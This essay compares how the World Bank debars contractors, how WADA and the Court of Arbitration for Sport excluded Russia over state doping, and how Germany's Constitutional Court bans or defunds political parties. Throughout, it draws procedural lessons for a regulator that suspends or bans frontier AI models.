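The World Bank divides the work of excluding a company among separate bodies, unlike the European Commission, which handles a case against an AI model from start to finish. The Bank lends money to governments for projects such as roads, clinics and power lines, and the governments use the money to hire contractors. A contractor that cheats can lose access to every contract the Bank finances. Between July 2006 and June 2025, the Bank sanctioned 850 companies and individuals in public-sector projects, according to its *Sanctions System Data Companion*.

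The Bank punishes five kinds of misconduct: corruption, fraud, collusion, coercion and obstruction of its investigators. It enforces a debarment by refusing to finance contracts with the debarred company.

### Who investigates, decides and reviews

The Integrity Vice Presidency, a department of the Bank, investigates contractors and refers cases for possible debarment. The National Law Review explains that Bank-financed contracts and the Bank's procurement guidelines give its investigators the right to inspect a contractor's records. When the head of the department thinks there is enough evidence, the investigators send a written accusation to the Office of Suspension and Debarment. They must include any evidence that would help the accused and hand over any they find later.

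The Bank's President appoints the officer who makes the first ruling. This officer either rejects the case or sends the company a notice with the accusation, the evidence and a recommended penalty. The recommendation takes effect if the company does not contest it within 90 days. Otherwise, the Sanctions Board decides the case afresh.

The Board has seven members, all from outside the Bank. The President nominates them, and the Executive Directors, who represent member governments, appoint them for a single term of up to six years. The World Bank's *WBG Sanctions Board Member Terms of Reference* describes a post that takes about 10 to 15 days a year, with a code of conduct that still applies after members leave. The Board usually meets twice a year.

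Bank management used to control the whole process. A committee of senior staff heard the cases and the President made the final decision. Between 1996 and 2002 the Bank concluded only 18 cases, debarring 74 parties, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Forget Me Not*. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, reviewed the process in 2002, and the Executive Directors approved the two-tier system in reforms of 2004 and 2006. The officer could now handle undisputed cases, leaving the Board to concentrate on the others.

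Even then, some Board members were Bank staff, who had to rule on accusations brought by their colleagues. The World Bank's *WBG Sanctions Board Statute* (2010) also let members seek reappointment after three years, which gave outsiders a reason to stay on good terms with management. The single term removes that incentive, although a former member might still want other work from a development bank.

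### The case against Aktif

Aktif Elektroteknik, a Turkish engineering company, led a joint venture that bid in 2016 for work on an emergency reconstruction project in Iraq. During the bidding, Aktif and its partner exchanged emails about payments to officials at Iraq's electricity ministry. Two days later the ministry recommended giving them the contract, according to Willkie's *World Bank debars Turkish engineering company for corrupt and fraudulent practices* (2026). The Bank audited Aktif, and its investigators eventually accused the company of corruption for making the payments and fraud for hiding them.

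The World Bank's *Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) sets out the rules for such a case. Before issuing a notice, the officer must find it more likely than not that the company committed the misconduct, which is a lower standard than a criminal court uses. The notice can also suspend the company from new Bank contracts until the case ends.

The officer can suspend a company before the investigators have finished. The investigators must already have sufficient evidence and expect to file an accusation within a year, and the misconduct must be serious enough for a debarment of at least two years. The company has 30 days to object, and the officer has another 30 to consider its objection. The suspension lasts six months, can be extended once by up to six more, and lapses if the investigators have not filed an accusation by then.

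After receiving a notice of proceedings, the company can send the officer a short written explanation before deciding whether to go to the Board. It may not see all the evidence against it. Since 2023 the officer has been able to withhold material if disclosing it might endanger someone or would break a promise to a company that reported its own misconduct. The investigators who request this must show that the accused company can still mount a meaningful defence. But the accused company doesn't see their request, so it cannot argue that the missing material matters.

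Either side can ask the Board for a hearing, and its chair can call one without a request. The Board applies the same standard of proof as the officer. In Aktif's case, it concluded that the company had paid the officials for help winning the contract and had concealed the payments. It debarred Aktif for at least one year and three months.

### How the Board sets the penalty

The World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) set a three-year debarment with conditional release as the starting point for every kind of misconduct. The officer and the Board then adjust it using suggested values, which they may depart from for good reason.

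| Factor | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Severity, such as senior managers' involvement | Add 1 to 5 years |
| Harm to the public or the project | Add 1 to 5 years |
| Interference with the investigation | Add 1 to 3 years |
| Breach of the proceedings' confidentiality | Add 1 to 3 years |
| Earlier sanctions by a development bank | Add 1 to 10 years |
| Minor role in the misconduct | Subtract up to 25 percent |
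| Pressure from an official or a superior | Subtract up to 25 percent |
| Voluntary corrective action | Subtract up to 50 percent |
| Long delay since the misconduct | Subtract up to 50 percent |
| Cooperation with the investigation | Subtract up to 50 percent |

Aktif's chief executive had taken part in the corruption, which counted against the company. The minimum increase for this is one year, which would have brought the penalty to four years, but the final penalty was less than a third of that. Willkie reports that the Board gave "significant mitigation" because at least seven years had passed since the misconduct and five since the audit. It gave smaller reductions for Aktif's limited cooperation and for its decision to stop bidding on other Bank projects. Under the guidelines, the Board should also consider any time a company has already spent suspended.

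The reduction for delay is fair to the company, which may have lost witnesses and records. But the Bank's own slowness can then shorten a ban meant to protect its projects.

The Board has published all its fully reasoned decisions since 2012. On 9 March 2026 it released its decision on Aktif, and the World Bank's *Issuance of Sanctions Board Decision No. 146* (2026) named the company and summarised its misconduct. When the Board clears a company, it publishes its reasoning but withholds the company's name.

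### The conditions for returning

Aktif can return after 15 months only if it has adopted and carried out a programme to prevent further misconduct. Other companies may have to discipline the people responsible, and individuals may have to complete ethics training. A company that meets its conditions early must normally still serve the minimum period. All 28 debarments that the Bank itself imposed in the year to June 2025 included conditional release.

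The Bank's Integrity Compliance Officer judges whether a company has met its conditions. In November 2025 the Bank updated its guidelines for compliance programmes for the first time in 15 years. They now call for regular risk assessments, tighter controls on bids and proof that the controls work in practice, according to Mondaq's *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines*. The guidelines give companies a much clearer target than Anthropic had when the Pentagon excluded it. But the Bank still has some discretion, because some published debarments require a programme that works "to the satisfaction of" the Bank.

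The separation of functions is weakest at this stage. *Key Changes In World Bank's New Compliance Updates* (Benitez and Rajan, 2026) points out that the compliance office belongs to the Integrity Vice Presidency. The department that accused a company therefore also decides whether it can return. Its staff know the company well, but they might hold the company's earlier resistance against it.

A company can ask the Sanctions Board to overturn a refusal of release that it considers arbitrary, but this rarely happens. Between July 2015 and June 2025 the Board decided only six matters other than ordinary appeals, a category that includes both disputes over release and requests to reconsider the Board's own rulings. Disputes may be rare because the compliance office treats companies fairly, or because companies do not want to antagonise the officials whose approval they need.

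The Bank can also impose conditions without a ban. Under the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 142* (2024), a company working in Vietnam remained eligible for contracts but would be debarred automatically for at least one year if it did not meet its conditions within three years and nine months. The Bank can debar a party indefinitely if the misconduct is severe and the Bank sees no reasonable prospect of reform. Some people debarred permanently under the rules of 1998 and 2001 had no formal way to seek release until the Bank created a procedure for them in March 2024.

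### Other banks honour the ban

In 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks, the African, Asian, European and Inter-American, agreed to enforce one another's debarments without retrying the cases. The agreement covers public debarments of more than a year. A bank can decline to enforce a debarment if doing so would conflict with its legal or institutional obligations.

A single ruling can therefore shut a company out of much of the development market. In the year to June 2025, the World Bank enforced 20 debarments imposed by other development banks. These included the Inter-American Development Bank's 11-year bans on the Ecuadorian telecommunications company Telconet, several related companies and two individuals. Since 2010, the agreement has extended the reach of debarments against more than 1,500 companies and people, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding Integrity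 in Development Finance* (2025).

This stops a company from cheating one bank and moving on to the next, but it also spreads mistakes. If the first bank's procedure was unfair, the company cannot get a fresh hearing from the other four.

### How often the outside judges decide

Of the 850 parties the Bank had sanctioned by June 2025, 425 did not contest the officer's recommendation and 263 settled. The Sanctions Board, made up of outside judges, sanctioned the other 162, fewer than one in five.

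Writing to the officer usually did not change the recommendation. Respondents submitted 195 explanations over the same period. The officer left the recommendation unchanged after 151, reduced the penalty after 40 and dropped the case after four.

The World Bank does not report how often, overall, the Board changes the officer's recommendations. In the year to June 2025, the Board issued two decisions and cleared the accused in both. The officer issued 13 notices that year and the Bank reached 19 settlements, according to Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026).

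One of the two decisions concerned a company accused of fraud and corruption in a Chinese water project. The Board found too little evidence to prove fraud or to hold the company responsible for an individual's corrupt acts. The other decision concerned a company and an individual accused over projects in Afghanistan and Kazakhstan. The officer had recommended debarring the company for at least three years and seven months, according to the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 145*, and had suspended both parties until the case ended. Both therefore lost access to new Bank contracts over accusations that the Board later found unproven.

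Two cases are too few to show how often the officer is wrong. Companies are also more likely to contest a weak accusation, so the Board probably sees an unusually large share of doubtful cases. But the results show that the second tier can change the outcome completely, even when both tiers apply the same standard of proof.

The Board takes a long time to correct a mistake. Over the past decade, contested cases took about ten months on average from appeal to decision, and about eleven if there was a hearing, not counting the investigation and the officer's review. Aktif's misconduct took place in 2016, about a decade before the Board debarred it.

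### Criticisms and the Bank's replies

An obvious objection is that the Bank judges companies accused of cheating on its own projects. Its President chooses both the officer who makes the first ruling and the candidates for the Board. The Board's chair since June 2025, Philip Daltrop, has spent most of his career at development banks, including 20 years at the Asian Development Bank, where he led the offices for procurement, integrity and internal audit. This experience is valuable, but a contractor might reasonably worry that he sees cases from a bank's point of view.

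The Bank replies that its judges are outsiders who take no direction from management. *Safeguarding Integrity in Development Finance*, written by two officials in the Board's secretariat, cites the decisions clearing the accused as evidence of impartiality. This is a fair point, because a board that only wanted to please the investigators would not have rejected both of its cases in one year. But those decisions don't show whether the Bank was fair to the 688 parties it sanctioned without a Board ruling.

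The role of member governments could introduce political bias. The sanctioned parties include 87 from China and 19 from the United States, but judging whether these totals reflect bias would require knowing how many companies from each country bid for Bank contracts. No single government can order a debarment, which makes political capture harder than it was at the Pentagon, where the Secretary decided alone.

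Companies also have no real chance of overturning a debarment in court. The Board's decisions are final, and the Bank has broad legal immunity as an international organisation. The Board can reconsider a case if decisive new evidence appears, but it would then be reviewing its own ruling. US procurement law, by contrast, lets a debarred contractor challenge the debarment in court.

The Bank justifies debarment as an administrative measure to protect development funds, which its founding treaty requires it to safeguard. A company chooses to seek Bank-financed work, accepts the anti-corruption rules when it does, and can still sell to everyone else if it is debarred. This last point has become weaker since 2010, because five development banks may now exclude a company at once. Private customers can also learn from the published decision that the Bank has found that the company engaged in corruption.

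Settlements receive even less outside scrutiny. The investigators negotiate the penalty with the accused, sometimes after proceedings have begun. In the year to June 2025, 16 of the 28 debarments came from settlements, as did all four of the milder sanctions. A company with a good defence may still accept a short ban because it fears a long suspension, and a guilty company with expensive lawyers may get a lighter penalty than it deserves.

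According to Noerr's *Bidder Beware*, the Bank's General Counsel must clear every settlement, and a further review confirms that the penalty is consistent with the sanctioning guidelines. These checks should catch an extreme penalty, but they do not test the evidence as a contested hearing would. The Board hears so few contested cases that it could review a random sample of settlements each year with little extra work.

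### What an AI regulator could borrow

An AI regulator would have to work faster than the Bank. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos in less than the 30 days that the Bank gives a suspended company to object. A model could lose its commercial value during a ten-month appeal, so a developer might win too late to sell it. A board that met twice a year could do little to prevent this.

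The sequence could still work on a much shorter timetable. A regulator might suspend a dangerous model at once, give the developer a few days to respond and require an outside panel to rule within two weeks. If the regulator failed to present its evidence in time, the suspension would lapse, as it does at the Bank. The panel would need members on call year-round and its own technical staff. This would be expensive, but the panel would hear only a handful of cases because there are so few frontier developers.

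The Bank's standard of proof would also need some adjustment. Investigators can use emails and bank records to show that a company probably paid a bribe. They cannot always show that a model will probably cause a disaster, and waiting until disaster is more likely than not would be reckless. The rules could instead require the regulator to prove that the model probably exceeded a published limit, as in Tarnwick's case. The people who set the limit would already have decided how much risk to tolerate.

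Conditional release would also work well for AI developers, because a laboratory can rerun the original test on a repaired model. That is often easier than judging whether a company has changed its culture. The result should go to someone outside the team that brought the case. It would also help to publish a starting penalty and the reasons for changing it, as the Bank does. An official who wanted to punish a developer for its criticism would then have to explain why its penalty was harsher than its rivals' penalties.

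The regulator could also copy the Bank's rules on affiliates and successors. The Bank can extend a debarment to companies under the same control, and to a new company that continues a significant part of the old one's business. Without such rules, an excluded AI developer could transfer its staff and model weights to a new company and carry on. A company that the Bank wrongly identifies as a successor can appeal to the Board, and an AI developer would need the same right.

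Bans on AI developers should be open to court review, unlike the World Bank's debarments. A debarred contractor loses one group of customers, while an AI developer ordered to withdraw a model may lose all its customers. A ban would also benefit the other frontier developers more than a debarment benefits most contractors, who have many competitors.

Governments might eventually honour one another's AI bans, as the development banks honour one another's debarments. This would make it harder for a developer to keep selling a dangerous model by moving to another country. But the five banks define misconduct similarly and follow broadly similar procedures, whereas governments may not. Under an automatic system for AI, Lutnick's unexplained letter of 12 June could have shut down Fable in every participating country. Each government should therefore enforce another's ban only after seeing the reasons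 and evidence and confirming that the developer has had a hearing.

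## How anti-doping bodies excluded Russia

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) checks whether sports bodies and national agencies do enough to catch athletes who take banned drugs. The contractors that the World Bank debars have no part in running the Bank, but sports bodies and governments fund WADA and choose much of its leadership. The Russian doping scandal severely tested this arrangement, because WADA had to act against one of the countries that help fund it.

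### Who governs WADA and pays for it

WADA is a private foundation under Swiss law, created in 1999. Its rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, binds the organisations that sign it, including the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federation for each sport, national Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies. Governments do not sign the Code, so WADA cannot bring a case against one directly.

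A 16-member executive committee manages the agency. According to WADA's *Executive Committee*, governments and the Olympic movement each appoint their own representatives, while the president, vice-president and some other members are meant to be independent of both. Governments pay annual dues, which the Olympic movement matches. WADA's budget for 2027 is $56.3 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). The United States and Britain owe millions of dollars a year, while Botswana and Benin owe $1,365 each.

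One advantage of shared control is that sports officials have little reason to hide a government's misconduct, and ministers have little reason to hide a federation's. But both sides lose something when WADA acts against a large country, because the IOC wants all the strongest teams at the Games and governments want medals. Sometimes the same person held posts in two organisations. When the worst of the Russian evidence came out in July 2016, WADA's president, Craig Reedie, was also a vice-president of the IOC.

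### The reports and the Rio Games

In December 2014 a German television documentary alleged systematic doping in Russian athletics. WADA appointed an independent commission, which in November 2015 confirmed widespread cheating and also found serious failures at the international athletics federation. WADA then declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) non-compliant with the Code and suspended the accreditation of the Moscow laboratory.

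The laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, alleged in May 2016 that the Russian state had organised the doping. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a member of the first commission, to investigate. CAS (2020), the arbitration award that later decided the Russian case, summarises McLaren's findings. If the laboratory's first test of a sample suggested a banned drug, an intermediary obtained the athlete's name from RUSADA and gave it to the deputy sports minister. If he ordered the laboratory to "save" the athlete, its staff reported the sample as clean and falsified their database to match. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, they passed sample bottles through a hole in the wall at night and replaced the urine.

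RUSADA and the laboratory were supposed to do different jobs, but this separation was no safeguard because one ministry could direct both.

WADA urged the IOC to consider refusing every Russian entry to that summer's Rio Olympics, but it could not order this. Less than two weeks before the opening ceremony, the IOC instead left each federation to decide which Russians could compete in its sport. More than 100 Russian athletes missed the Games, according to *Scandalul dopajului din Rusia revine în atenție* (Teodoreanu, 2026). The International Paralympic Committee, which had the same report, excluded the whole Russian team from the Rio Paralympics.

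The IOC reasonably argued that clean athletes should not suffer for a ministry's fraud, but it let other bodies decide who could compete, and those bodies might want Russian stars, hosts or sponsors for their next championships. Before the 2018 Winter Games, the IOC itself suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it $15 million and admitted only athletes who could show that the doping schemes had not tainted them.

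### The compliance procedure of 2018

In a legal note, WADA (2021) concedes that it had no proper legal basis to pursue the case before April 2018. Its *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2018) took effect that month, but only for new cases. The updated *2027 International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories (ISCCS)* keeps the same basic sequence.

WADA's staff monitor the signatories through questionnaires and audits. If they find a fault, they give the signatory a deadline to correct it. A signatory that misses the deadline goes before the Compliance Review Committee, whose members must be politically neutral and must step aside if they have a conflict of interest. The committee recommends whether to accuse the signatory. WADA's executive committee then approves a formal notice, which proposes the penalties and the conditions for ending them.

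The accused organisation has 21 days to object to WADA's notice, as WADA explained when it brought a case against South Africa's anti-doping agency in 2023. If the organisation doesn't object, the notice becomes final, as an uncontested recommendation does at the World Bank. If it objects, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) decides the case, and all the other signatories must carry out the ruling.

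In 2015, WADA's own board declared RUSADA non-compliant. Under the 2018 procedure, if an organisation contests an accusation of non-compliance, the Court of Arbitration for Sport decides the case instead of WADA. This protects organisations from a hostile WADA executive committee, but it does much less to protect athletes from a timid one, because the committee must still approve each accusation and can block a case before it reaches the court.

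### The altered laboratory data

WADA wanted the Moscow laboratory's database to identify athletes whose positive tests had disappeared. In October 2017 a whistleblower supplied an extract, and WADA made access to the original a condition of RUSADA's reinstatement. Russian officials refused, saying criminal investigators had sealed the material. The Compliance Review Committee twice advised WADA not to reinstate RUSADA.

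In September 2018 WADA gave way and reinstated RUSADA, this time on the committee's advice, after the sports minister promised less than WADA had requested. But it also required RUSADA and the ministry to deliver authentic data by 31 December. The concession gave WADA a case it could enforce, despite looking weak, because the new standard covered a broken promise about the data but not the original doping scheme.

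WADA's experts finally copied the data, more than 23 terabytes, in January 2019. They found that someone had deleted records, backdated files and planted messages to make it appear that Rodchenkov had invented the scheme to extort money from athletes. Some of the tampering took place while WADA's team was in the laboratory copying the data.

WADA opened a formal case in September 2019 and gave RUSADA about three weeks to explain. In November, the Compliance Review Committee recommended a four-year package of penalties. The executive committee adopted it unanimously on 9 December, and RUSADA objected later that month.

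### What the court kept and what it cut

The IOC founded CAS in 1984. A separate council has run the court since 1994, but Olympic bodies choose many of the council's members. WADA and RUSADA each named one of the three arbitrators, and those two picked the panel's president from a special list that CAS compiles using unpublished criteria. The panel held that this secrecy did not make its members biased, though it was in effect judging how its own president had been chosen.

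RUSADA argued that it could not be held responsible for unknown people in a laboratory it did not control. The panel rejected this because a government could otherwise sabotage its national anti-doping agency without consequences. It found that senior levels of the Russian government had been involved, and agreed with WADA that the offence "could hardly be more serious". In its ruling of 17 December 2020, the panel still halved the length of the penalty.

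| WADA's request | The court's ruling |
|---|---|
| Penalties for four years | Two years |
| No Russian flag or anthem at the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships | Accepted, but uniforms could carry the national colours, and the word "Russia" if "Neutral Athlete" was equally prominent |
| Athletes to show that the tampering did not implicate them | Rejected |
| No major events in Russia, and no bid for the 2032 Games | Accepted, except for the ban on bidding for 2032 |
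| No government officials at major events | Accepted for the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships |
| No senior Russian Olympic or Paralympic officials at major events | Rejected |

The panel thought the penalties should go no further than necessary. It was unwilling to make athletes search 23 terabytes of data to prove that other people's tampering had nothing to do with them. WADA objected that the guilty athletes were so hard to identify because of the tampering. Both arguments have force, but the panel could have compromised by adopting another WADA proposal, which required athletes to pass a minimum number of drug tests before each event and would not have made anyone search a database.

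Russia sent more than 300 athletes to the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, where they won 71 medals, according to Business Standard's *IOC eases Russia's path to full member return for LA 2028 Olympics*. Many people would call that a light punishment for a state that had run a doping programme and then forged the evidence.

Even so, separating the accuser from the judge limited self-dealing. In 2016 the federations that organised the competitions chose which Russians to admit. In 2020 the IOC and the ice hockey federation could address the panel but had no vote. WADA could not impose its preferred penalty, and the court's published reasons let outsiders see where the court had disagreed with WADA.

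### Moving testing away from the federations

A federation that tests its own athletes has a conflict of interest, because it risks losing sponsors whenever it catches a star. In 2020 a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack, former president of the international athletics federation (now World Athletics), of corruption over the concealment of Russian doping cases. By then the federation had moved testing, investigation and prosecution to the Athletics Integrity Unit, which it created in 2017 with a separate board. A tribunal outside the unit rules on the charges.

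Many other sports use the International Testing Agency (ITA), which Olympic leaders first proposed in October 2015. Under the principles in ITA's *Structure*, WADA could not found or run the agency, because WADA supervises anti-doping work and would have been checking its own. The IOC founded it instead. Sports bodies proposed its board members, and a panel set up by WADA vetted them. Three of the first five members still represented sports bodies, according to WADA. One of the three, Kirsty Coventry, is now president of the IOC.

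By November 2026 the ITA was doing day-to-day anti-doping work for 89 federations, and cycling's federation had agreed to let it also handle cases after a positive test. A federation official would find it much harder to bury a result that outsiders have already seen. But federations decide how much work to delegate, and one that disliked the results could presumably take some back.

None of this would have stopped the Russian scheme, which depended on a national agency and a laboratory under government influence. ITA's chair told a June 2025 board meeting that he or she hoped public authorities would now meet the standards of independence they had once demanded of sport, according to the minutes (ITA, 2026). A Mile A Minute reports that WADA's board took a step in this direction in November 2026 by restricting the role of a host country's anti-doping agency in planning tests and choosing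 which athletes to test at its own Games.

### Russia's route back

The court's penalties expired in December 2022, but RUSADA is still non-compliant. A remote audit in September 2022 had found that Russian sports law conflicted with the Code, and WADA took a second case to CAS. Russia amended the law in June 2026. WADA then accepted that only the legal costs remained in dispute, according to the Russian sports minister in Kommersant's *Спор WADA и РУСАДА завершится после урегулирования вопроса судебных расходов*.

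RUSADA must also pass an audit. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says he cannot send staff to Moscow while drones are landing there. RUSADA's head, Veronika Loginova, has suggested holding the audit in Istanbul and said the agency could go to court if the delay continues, according to Sport-Express' *РУСАДА будет добиваться восстановления статуса после завершения разбирательства в CAS*.

Bańka has good reason to want an inspection in Moscow, given what happened to the laboratory's data. But WADA can prolong RUSADA's exclusion indefinitely by not carrying one out, although RUSADA can ask CAS to rule on whether it has met its conditions.

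Russian athletes are returning to international competition before RUSADA has been reinstated. In July 2026 the IOC provisionally lifted a separate suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, imposed because the committee had absorbed sports organisations in occupied parts of Ukraine. Returning athletes must first pass several tests in a programme run by the ITA (Donmez, 2026, *IOC provisionally lifts Russian Olympic Committee suspension*). This requirement resembles the testing condition that the court did not adopt in 2020. The IOC's advice does not bind the federations, and World Athletics has kept its ban.

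### The Chinese swimmers and the unpaid US dues

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency concluded that they had unknowingly eaten contaminated food, and they remained eligible for the Tokyo Olympics. The German broadcaster ARD revealed the tests in April 2024. WADA said it had not acted because it could not disprove the Chinese explanation, according to RIA Novosti's *WADA отклонило требование США об аудите* (2026). Travis Tygart, head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused WADA and the Chinese agency of a cover-up, and WADA sued his agency for defamation.

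An independent investigation cleared WADA's conduct, according to Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*. The case still exposed a gap, because nobody outside WADA had to check a national agency's decision not to pursue its own country's athletes. WADA's *Working Group on the Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) proposed having an independent expert review such cases.

The United States withheld its WADA dues of about $3.6 million in 2024 under President Biden, then $3.8 million in 2025 and almost $4 million in 2026 under President Trump. Under WADA's statutes, a country that does not pay loses its seats on the governing bodies, and the United States left the executive committee in January 2025. A law of February 2026 sets aside $3.7 million for WADA but withholds it until outside experts and auditors show that WADA's leaders are doing their duty (AP, *At Olympics, anti-doping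 watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026).

WADA replied that accountants from PwC already audit its finances every year, and that it has an internal auditor and a risk committee. This only partly answers the American demand for an audit, because financial audits reveal little about how WADA handled the swimmers. More persuasively, WADA pointed out that governments had agreed to unconditional dues when they founded it, and warned of chaos if each attached its own terms. China, for example, could then demand that WADA leave its swimmers alone in return for its dues.

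In February Bańka called WADA "financially very stable". By November its risk and audit committee ranked money as the agency's biggest risk, and WADA had already cut some of the research funding planned for 2026 (Carveth, 2026, *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*). The United States still owed $11.4 million, although it and WADA were exchanging letters shortly before the November meetings. The US contribution for 2026 equals about 7 percent of the 2027 budget, and the loss could double because the Olympic movement matches government payments. WADA has not received Russia's dues either, which Russia blames on banking sanctions.

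There is no sign that the missing money has changed a ruling, and WADA has refused the audit. But the withheld dues have weakened WADA, because it may fail to detect some drugs without the research it can no longer fund. WADA has considered a rule that could keep officials from non-paying countries away from major events, but it postponed the decision in March. With the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, such a rule might well get the Americans to pay. However, WADA would then be using exclusion to collect its own income, which is a form of self-dealing.

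The reforms after the Russian scandal made accusers, testers and judges more independent of one another, but funders could still stop paying. WADA could reduce the funders' leverage by building a reserve large enough to cover a few years of missing dues. An AI regulator funded by its industry would need such a reserve even more, because if five frontier developers shared the cost equally, one could remove a fifth of the budget by refusing to pay.

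## Why only a court can ban a political party in Germany

Politicians who want a party banned usually compete with it for votes. This conflict of interest is plainer than the one at WADA, where the governments and sports bodies behind the agency sometimes stand to lose when it punishes a cheat. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets politicians apply for a ban but leaves the decision to the Federal Constitutional Court. The party stays legal until the Court has ruled, whereas the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had already begun when US judges reviewed it.

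Rensmann, in *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy*, recalls that the Weimar Republic had no defence against a totalitarian movement that used the democratic process to destroy it. The Nazis then banned every rival party in 1933. By 1949, when the Basic Law took effect, Germans had seen both the danger of having no defence and the danger of party bans.

### Article 21

Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour shows that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) limits this order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy or for abolishing the federal states.

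Only three bodies can apply for a ban on a nationwide party: the Bundestag (the elected parliament), the Bundesrat (which represents the state governments) and the federal government. A state government can apply only against a party that operates solely in that state. No minister can start a case alone. Bürgerbeauftragte Rheinland-Pfalz (2025), a state ombudsman's office, reports the argument that such an important and risky step should be left to bodies that decide collectively.

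The Court first hears the party and decides whether the application has enough substance to proceed. A ban, or any other ruling against the party, needs a two-thirds majority of the panel, which means six of its eight judges. The judges serve a single term of 12 years. The Bundestag elects half of them and the Bundesrat the other half, each by a two-thirds majority, so a governing coalition usually needs opposition votes to appoint a judge.

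Still, two of the three possible applicants choose the judges. In 2016 the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which was fighting a ban, accused the Bundesrat of deliberately failing to replace a judge whose term had expired, to improve the chances of a ban. The Court found that it was properly composed.

Until the Court rules, no authority may act against a party's existence, however hostile the party is to the constitution. An interior ministry can ban an ordinary association by its own order, but the Associations Act (reproduced by Legislationline) exempts political parties. The domestic intelligence services may still watch a party and recruit informants inside it.

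### The early bans and the failed case of 2003

The Court has banned two parties: the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In the Communist Party case, it held that it could ban a party even if the party had no foreseeable prospect of achieving its aims. By then prosecutors had already broken up the communist organisations around the party and imprisoned many of their leaders. The Court's exclusive power to ban parties had protected the party itself, but not the groups and people it relied on.

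In 2001 the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban the NPD. Their applications quoted party members who turned out to be informants for the intelligence services. According to the weekly newspaper Jungle World, nearly all the party's executive committees included one or two informants, and sometimes three. In March 2003, three of the seven judges hearing the case voted against continuing because of the informants. Continuing required a two-thirds majority, so the Court dropped the case without deciding whether the NPD was unconstitutional.

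An informant on a party's executive committee takes money from the state while helping to decide what the party says and does. He may make the extreme statement that the government later quotes, or encourage a colleague to make it. The Federal Constitutional Court noted in 2017 that outsiders usually cannot trace how much influence an informant had, so it does not require proof of that influence.

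The state must now withdraw informants and undercover officers from the party's national and state executive committees by the time it announces that it will seek a ban. The applicant must show that its evidence does not come from them, and it may not use intelligence about the party's legal strategy. Surveillance can otherwise continue. A serious breach normally ends the case, but the Court can proceed if the danger from the party clearly outweighs the unfairness.

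The Bundesrat applied alone in December 2013. To show that it had followed these rules, it submitted written assurances from interior ministers and other officials that no informants had sat on the NPD's executive committees since 6 December 2012. The Court asked for further proof in 2015 and accepted partly redacted documents. It reasoned that the ministers were not the applicants and would take a serious political risk by giving a false assurance. The first point is weak, because the Bundesrat consists of the state governments to which those ministers belong. An independent inspector with access to the full files could have checked the assurances.

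### Too weak to ban

The Court unanimously rejected the application on 17 January 2017. It found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and that it was working systematically towards this. But the Court abandoned its 1956 rule and now requires specific and weighty evidence that a party could succeed, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains.

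The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the federal or state parliaments. It had won 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election and held about one in a thousand local council seats. It had escaped a ban only because of this weakness, so the Court refused to reimburse its legal costs.

The judges denied that they were weighing whether a ban would be proportionate. Backes argues in an article on the judgment that the new test requires them to do so and moderately raises the threshold for a ban. The test prevents the state from dissolving a party that poses no real threat. It also means the state can act only once a party has substantial support, when a ban would affect many more voters and benefit the party's rivals more.

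### Losing public money

Politicians quickly created a lesser sanction, cutting off extremist parties' state funding. In March 2017 the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Begleitgesetzes zum Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes* (2017) proposed the detailed rules, and parliament amended Article 21 that year. The same three bodies can apply to cut off a party's funding, and the same court decides. The party must be working to undermine or abolish the democratic order but, unlike with a ban, it doesn't matter whether the party could succeed. The exclusion from funding lasts six years and ends the tax advantages for the party and its donors.

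All three bodies used this procedure against the NPD, which had renamed itself Die Heimat. In January 2024 the Court unanimously excluded the party from state funding. Die Heimat had already lost its entitlement after winning only 0.1 percent of the vote in 2021, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). The ruling therefore cost the party little immediate income, but would block new payments if its share of the vote recovered.

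Any of the three bodies can ask the Court to extend the exclusion by another six years. If it asks at least six months before the exclusion ends, the party stays excluded until the Court decides, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Gesetz über das Bundesverfassungsgericht*, an official extract from the Court's governing law. Any delay therefore disadvantages the party, whereas at the World Bank an early suspension lapses if the investigators miss their deadline.

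### Carrying out a ban

When the Court bans a party, it must also order its dissolution and forbid anyone to create a substitute. It may confiscate the party's assets for charitable purposes. Authorities chosen by the state governments carry out the ruling. In Bavaria these are the district governments, county offices, municipalities and police, according to Gesetze Bayern's *ZustV*.

If the party operates in several states, the federal interior minister issues orders to keep enforcement uniform. The Political Parties Act, translated in Leiden University's *Germany* (2004), also lets the Constitutional Court arrange enforcement itself. An objection to an enforcement measure does not suspend it, but administrative courts must send questions of fundamental importance to the Constitutional Court. People who keep a banned party going can face up to five years in prison.

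A banned party's members might carry on under another name. The Constitutional Court decides whether a party is a substitute for the banned one if it existed before the ban or has seats in the Bundestag or a state parliament. Bundestag researchers explain that the authorities can decide this for other parties and associations. This spares the state a new constitutional case each time members regroup under a new name. However, it also lets officials shut down a small new party by declaring it a substitute for a banned one, so the party needs quick access to an administrative court.

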